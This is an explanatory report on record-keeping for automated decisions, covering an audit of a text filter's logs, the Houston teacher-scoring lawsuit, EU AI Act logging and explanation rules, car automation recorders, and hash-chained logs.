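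The output guard was designed to check responses from tools, but the test contained none, so the pipeline gave it the opening of the user's text instead. The guard looks for words such as "password", so it blocked a question about how to reset a forgotten one. The guard caused all 23 of the filter's wrongful blocks, so the filter's rate of wrongful blocking does not measure the performance of the stages that were meant to judge the input.

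Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had to infer that the guard made these 27 blocks, because the log records the same reason for them as for the 1,525 texts that the filter allowed, a score below the referral threshold. Only the guard can change a decision from allow to block, and 24 of the 27 blocked texts contained one of its keywords, while none of the allowed texts did. A log of the input to each stage would have made the inference unnecessary.

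The odd behaviour of the block threshold was found by luck, because the test set happened to contain 1,120 groups of identical texts. In 13 of these groups, the filter did not treat all the copies alike, and the exception was always among the first 48 texts. This happened because, in the code, a calibration component supplies the thresholds for each request and uses different ones during a warm-up period of 50 requests. To replay one decision, an investigator would therefore need the component's state at that moment or all the earlier requests in order. The position of the random number generator was similarly omitted in the snapshot experiments.

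### The score that nobody logged

An auditor needs the referral threshold to check why the filter referred a text to a person. The released code contains four possible values: 0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49. The deployment files, which an auditor would probably trust most, use 0.42.

The records show that the semantic stage must have used a different threshold, 0.36. The stage lowers some scores to 0.05 below its threshold and raises others to 0.02 below it, so a threshold of 0.36 would produce clusters at 0.31 and 0.34. The log has 158 scores of exactly 0.31 and 88 of exactly 0.34, and it has no such clusters where the other three candidate thresholds would produce them.

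That still doesn't let anyone check a referral, because the policy stage applies the threshold to the combined decision score, which the developers did not log. Of the 1,552 texts with a recorded score "below the referral threshold", 1,030 have a semantic score of 0.36 or more. This isn't necessarily an error, since the combined score may have been lower, but nobody can confirm that from the log. The log also contains nothing that indicates the block threshold. An investigator who recomputed the combined scores with the original code would still lack the thresholds that the calibration component supplied.

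An outsider can therefore recover what the filter received, because the texts are public, but not everything the policy stage received. Rerunning all 5,000 texts in the original order, with the combined score and thresholds logged, could recover the rest. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose a new run that logs these values but have not done it. They also recommend that developers log the input and output of every stage. For a text filter, that adds a few numbers and a short text to each record.

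Records should also preserve the original decision, such as a block or a referral. The filter's false alarm rate on harmless texts was 11.7% if referrals count as alarms and 1.5% if only blocks do. Neither figure shows that the filter referred 68.5% of all texts to a person, a workload few organisations could handle.

Full texts can sometimes make up for other missing records. The developers no longer had the script that had generated 3,281 of the test texts by adding standard wording to existing ones, but they matched 3,240 of them to their sources by comparing the wording. They could not have done this with only a hash of each text, because a text and a longer version of it have unrelated hashes.

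The audit covers one small system, so it can't show how common such faults are elsewhere. The developers audited the system themselves, but the faults they reported are credible because they had unusual access and published findings that contradicted their own earlier papers.

### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly by their students' progress in standardised tests. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract.

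A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software called EVAAS. In outline, the software compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error to get a "Teacher Gain Index", which determined the rating.

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
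| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

In an invented example, a teacher's students progress 3 points less than average, with a standard error of 1.5. The index is −3/1.5 = −2.00, and the teacher is rated "below". If the gap were 3.02 points, the index would be −2.01 and the teacher would be rated "well below". The teachers' expert testified that such a small difference has no meaning, but it changes the rating, so the district's argument that teachers had no right to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point" was weak.

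### Why the teachers could not recompute a score

The last two steps are simple arithmetic, but the comparison with other students involved many layers of calculation. A teacher would have needed much more information than the district provided to check it.

| Needed to recompute the score | Did the teacher have it? |
|---|---|
| A list of the students linked to the teacher, with the share of teaching credited | Yes |
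| Those students' complete test results | At most in part |
| The results of the students used for comparison across the state | No |
| SAS's equations, code, decision rules and assumptions | No |

The district did not have SAS's code either, and it did not check the scores or hire anyone to do so. It conceded that a teacher's attempt to replicate a score would fail. The teachers' expert had partial access to the code, far more than any teacher had, and also failed. An auditor who is shown only "the relevant parts" of a company's system may have the same problem.

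Even a proven mistake was hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay for the analysis again, and other teachers' results might change.

As a simplified example, suppose three classes improve by 10, 12 and 14 points and each teacher's score is the difference from the average of 12. The scores are −2, 0 and +2. If the third class's improvement is corrected to 17 points, the average rises to 13 and the scores become −3, −1 and +4, so the other two teachers' scores fall. With thousands of classes, one correction would probably shift the other scores only slightly, but a shift of 0.01 can be enough to change a rating.

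The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas concluded that the accuracy of each score depended on the accuracy of all the others. A teacher would therefore need the data behind every score to be sure her own was right. A system that ranks people against each other has no separate input for each person, unlike the insurer's model in the earlier example, which processes one claim at a time.

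### What the court decided in 2017

The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014, and the district asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. On 4 May 2017 the judge denied that request on one claim, that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure. Someone who faces dismissal must be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error, and the judge found that these teachers had no meaningful way to do so.

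The judge relied on a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but the appeals court held that this was no substitute for the samples. In the Houston case, the test data and the code were the equivalent of the samples.

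The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to SAS's trade secrets. The judge agreed, but held that the district could not use secrecy to justify violating its employees' rights. If an agency bases serious employment decisions on a secret algorithm that makes a fair procedure impossible, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

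The district won on the other claims. The judge held that a government may use a "blunt" measure as long as it has some rational connection to the goal, and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The court did not find that any particular score was wrong. Replaying the calculation could show whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data, but not whether the score measured good teaching. The court treated these as separate questions.

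The two sides settled in October 2017, before the case reached a final judgment. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge the scores, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. The district also paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

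### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, policing and the evaluation of workers, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. If Houston were in the EU and its teacher-scoring software counted as AI, the Act would probably class the software as high-risk.

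The general rule in the European Commission's *Article 12* is that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, or monitoring its operation. The article does not define an event further or expressly require records of the input, the software version or the settings.

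Engineers can interpret the EU AI Act's record-keeping requirement more broadly. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each use of a model, giving datasets version identifiers and assigning each training run its own number. These records would help an auditor considerably, and a company could hardly identify some risks without storing inputs. But another company could log only times, outcomes and error messages and argue that it had complied.

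Two further articles govern how long the logs must be kept. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed. The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

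Six months is short compared with how long disputes take. If a Houston teacher received a low score in 2012, a six-month log would have expired before the union sued in 2014. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" may require a longer period for decisions that people can appeal, but the Act initially leaves that judgement to the provider and the deployer.

The most detailed logging rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face from a camera in a database. Here the log must contain at least:

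- when each use of the system started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

Suppose police compare 100,000 faces with a watchlist and the system reports three matches. The log must include the three matched images but need not include the other 99,997. An investigator can re-examine a wrongful match but not a missed one, because nobody has to keep the image of a wanted person the system failed to recognise. Privacy is a good reason for this limit, since the police would otherwise accumulate pictures of everyone who walked past.

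Even for a match, the minimum log may not be enough for a replay. The rule does not expressly require the similarity score, the threshold or the software version. It is also unclear whether the log need only name the database or its contents at the time must be recoverable, and CASCADE's log had the same kind of gap.

### The postponement and the right to an explanation

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. For example, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were still drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging, in 2025.

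Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. New units of the same model are also exempt. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting the logging rules. The exemption for systems intended for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030.

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. People who suffer legal or similarly significant effects from a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

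The EU's July regulation did not postpone this right, which starts on 2 August 2026 according to a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). But its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A deployer could also rely on the exemption for older systems.

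The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 does not expressly provide the means to do so. An employer whose recruitment system rejects an applicant may satisfy the article by explaining that the main reason was her short work history. But if the software that read her CV dropped her longest job, she can discover this only by seeing the text that reached the model.

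Public authorities have stronger powers. Under the July regulation, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. For systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts and order companies to provide access, explain their systems and retain data, although a retention order doesn't help if the company has already deleted the data.

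### What an automated car has to record

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, sets precise logging rules for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, but it doesn't require a record of the system's input. The car's recorder must log the date and time whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running.

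These entries can settle whether the driver or the software was in control. They do not include camera images, lidar readings, or the software's classifications of other road users. A separate crash recorder stores physical data such as speed. The NTSB could not have produced its timeline of the Tempe crash from these two devices alone.

The records differ because they serve different purposes. A regulator can assign responsibility from a few time-stamped events per journey, but an engineer needs the sensor data, at least for the seconds before the crash, to find out why the car did not brake.

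### Edited records and missing records

Even a complete record is of little use if the operator can change it without being detected. One protection is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. If someone edits record 300, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in record 301. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a free tool by Brian Kuan that builds a hash chain for AI agents' records, and anyone with the log can check it for changes.

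The chain does not prove that the log is complete. An operator who controls it can delete a day's records, recalculate all the later hashes and present a chain with no visible break. To address this, Kuan proposes that a witness outside the operator's control regularly store the number of records and the latest hash.

Suppose the log has 500 records at noon, and the witness stores that number and the hash of record 500. If the operator later deletes record 300 and rebuilds the chain, the log will have 499 records and a different final hash. Adding an invented record would restore the number but not the hash. Kuan plans to sell a witness service to fund his work, so he has a financial interest in this argument, but the reasoning holds whoever provides the service.

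A witness can't detect an action that the software never recorded, or a record that the operator removed before the noon check. More frequent checks leave the operator less time to remove records, but detecting unrecorded actions requires an independent source, such as the second log in Khatchadourian's test. A company could also give everyone affected by a decision the number and hash of their record, so that they could later demand to see it.

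Missing records are a practical problem too. Kuan cites a July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days and investigators could retrieve only some of its logs.

A hash chain also does not improve what is in the records. If CASCADE's developers had used one, it would have protected the semantic scores, but the decision scores would still have been missing.

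### Privacy, secrecy and cost

A full record of an input often contains sensitive information about the person concerned and others, so Kuan's tool stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw values. Nobody can rebuild an input from these. But if the original survives elsewhere, such as in a hospital's files, someone can use the hash to confirm that it matches the recorded input.

Hashing gives weak protection when there are few possible values. A century contains only about 36,500 dates of birth, so anyone can hash them all in a moment and see which one matches the recorded hash. Adding a secret value before hashing prevents this, as long as that value stays secret.

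Redaction also changes the input. If an insurer replaces names and diagnoses with placeholders, the model may decide differently, and a later replay would test the redacted text instead of the original. The insurer could measure the difference by running the model repeatedly on each version while it still has both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping an unaltered source record and deriving other versions from it, because nobody can recover an overwritten original. For personal data, a reasonable compromise is to keep the original under tight restrictions until the deadline for complaints has passed, and longer if someone complains.

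Controlled access can protect both privacy and trade secrets. In Houston, an examiner bound by confidentiality could have recomputed a teacher's score from every student's results without showing the teacher those results. The examiner would have needed all of the code and data. It is uncertain whether this arrangement would have satisfied the court. In *Banks*, the controllers were entitled to a test on their own behalf, which suggests that the examiner would have to act for the teacher, not the district.

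An examiner who works on the company's computers also has to trust the company's replay environment. The examiner can test that environment by replaying past decisions without changes, but only if they choose the decisions and compare the results with an independently protected record.

The EU rules for the AI Office are similar. Companies under investigation can see the office's file under terms that protect business secrets, but the office can still use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. None of this gives the person affected by a decision a right to replay it.

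Storage costs vary widely with the type of input. An input of 1,200 tokens takes up about 5 kilobytes as plain English text. An insurer that makes 10,000 decisions a day would produce 50 megabytes of inputs daily, or about 9 gigabytes in six months, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Cost is a poor reason not to store the text that reached a language model. It is a more reasonable objection for cameras and lidar, and for recommender systems that copy a user's whole history with every request, as Meta found.

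An operator that can't afford to store everything can keep full records only around certain events, such as a crash or a complaint. This misses errors that trigger no event, such as the camera system's failure to recognise the wanted person. The operator could also keep full records of a random 1% of decisions and note the sampling probability, as web services do with their choices. This sample would give a fair estimate of how often the system makes each kind of error, but it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of including the decision a particular person wanted to challenge.
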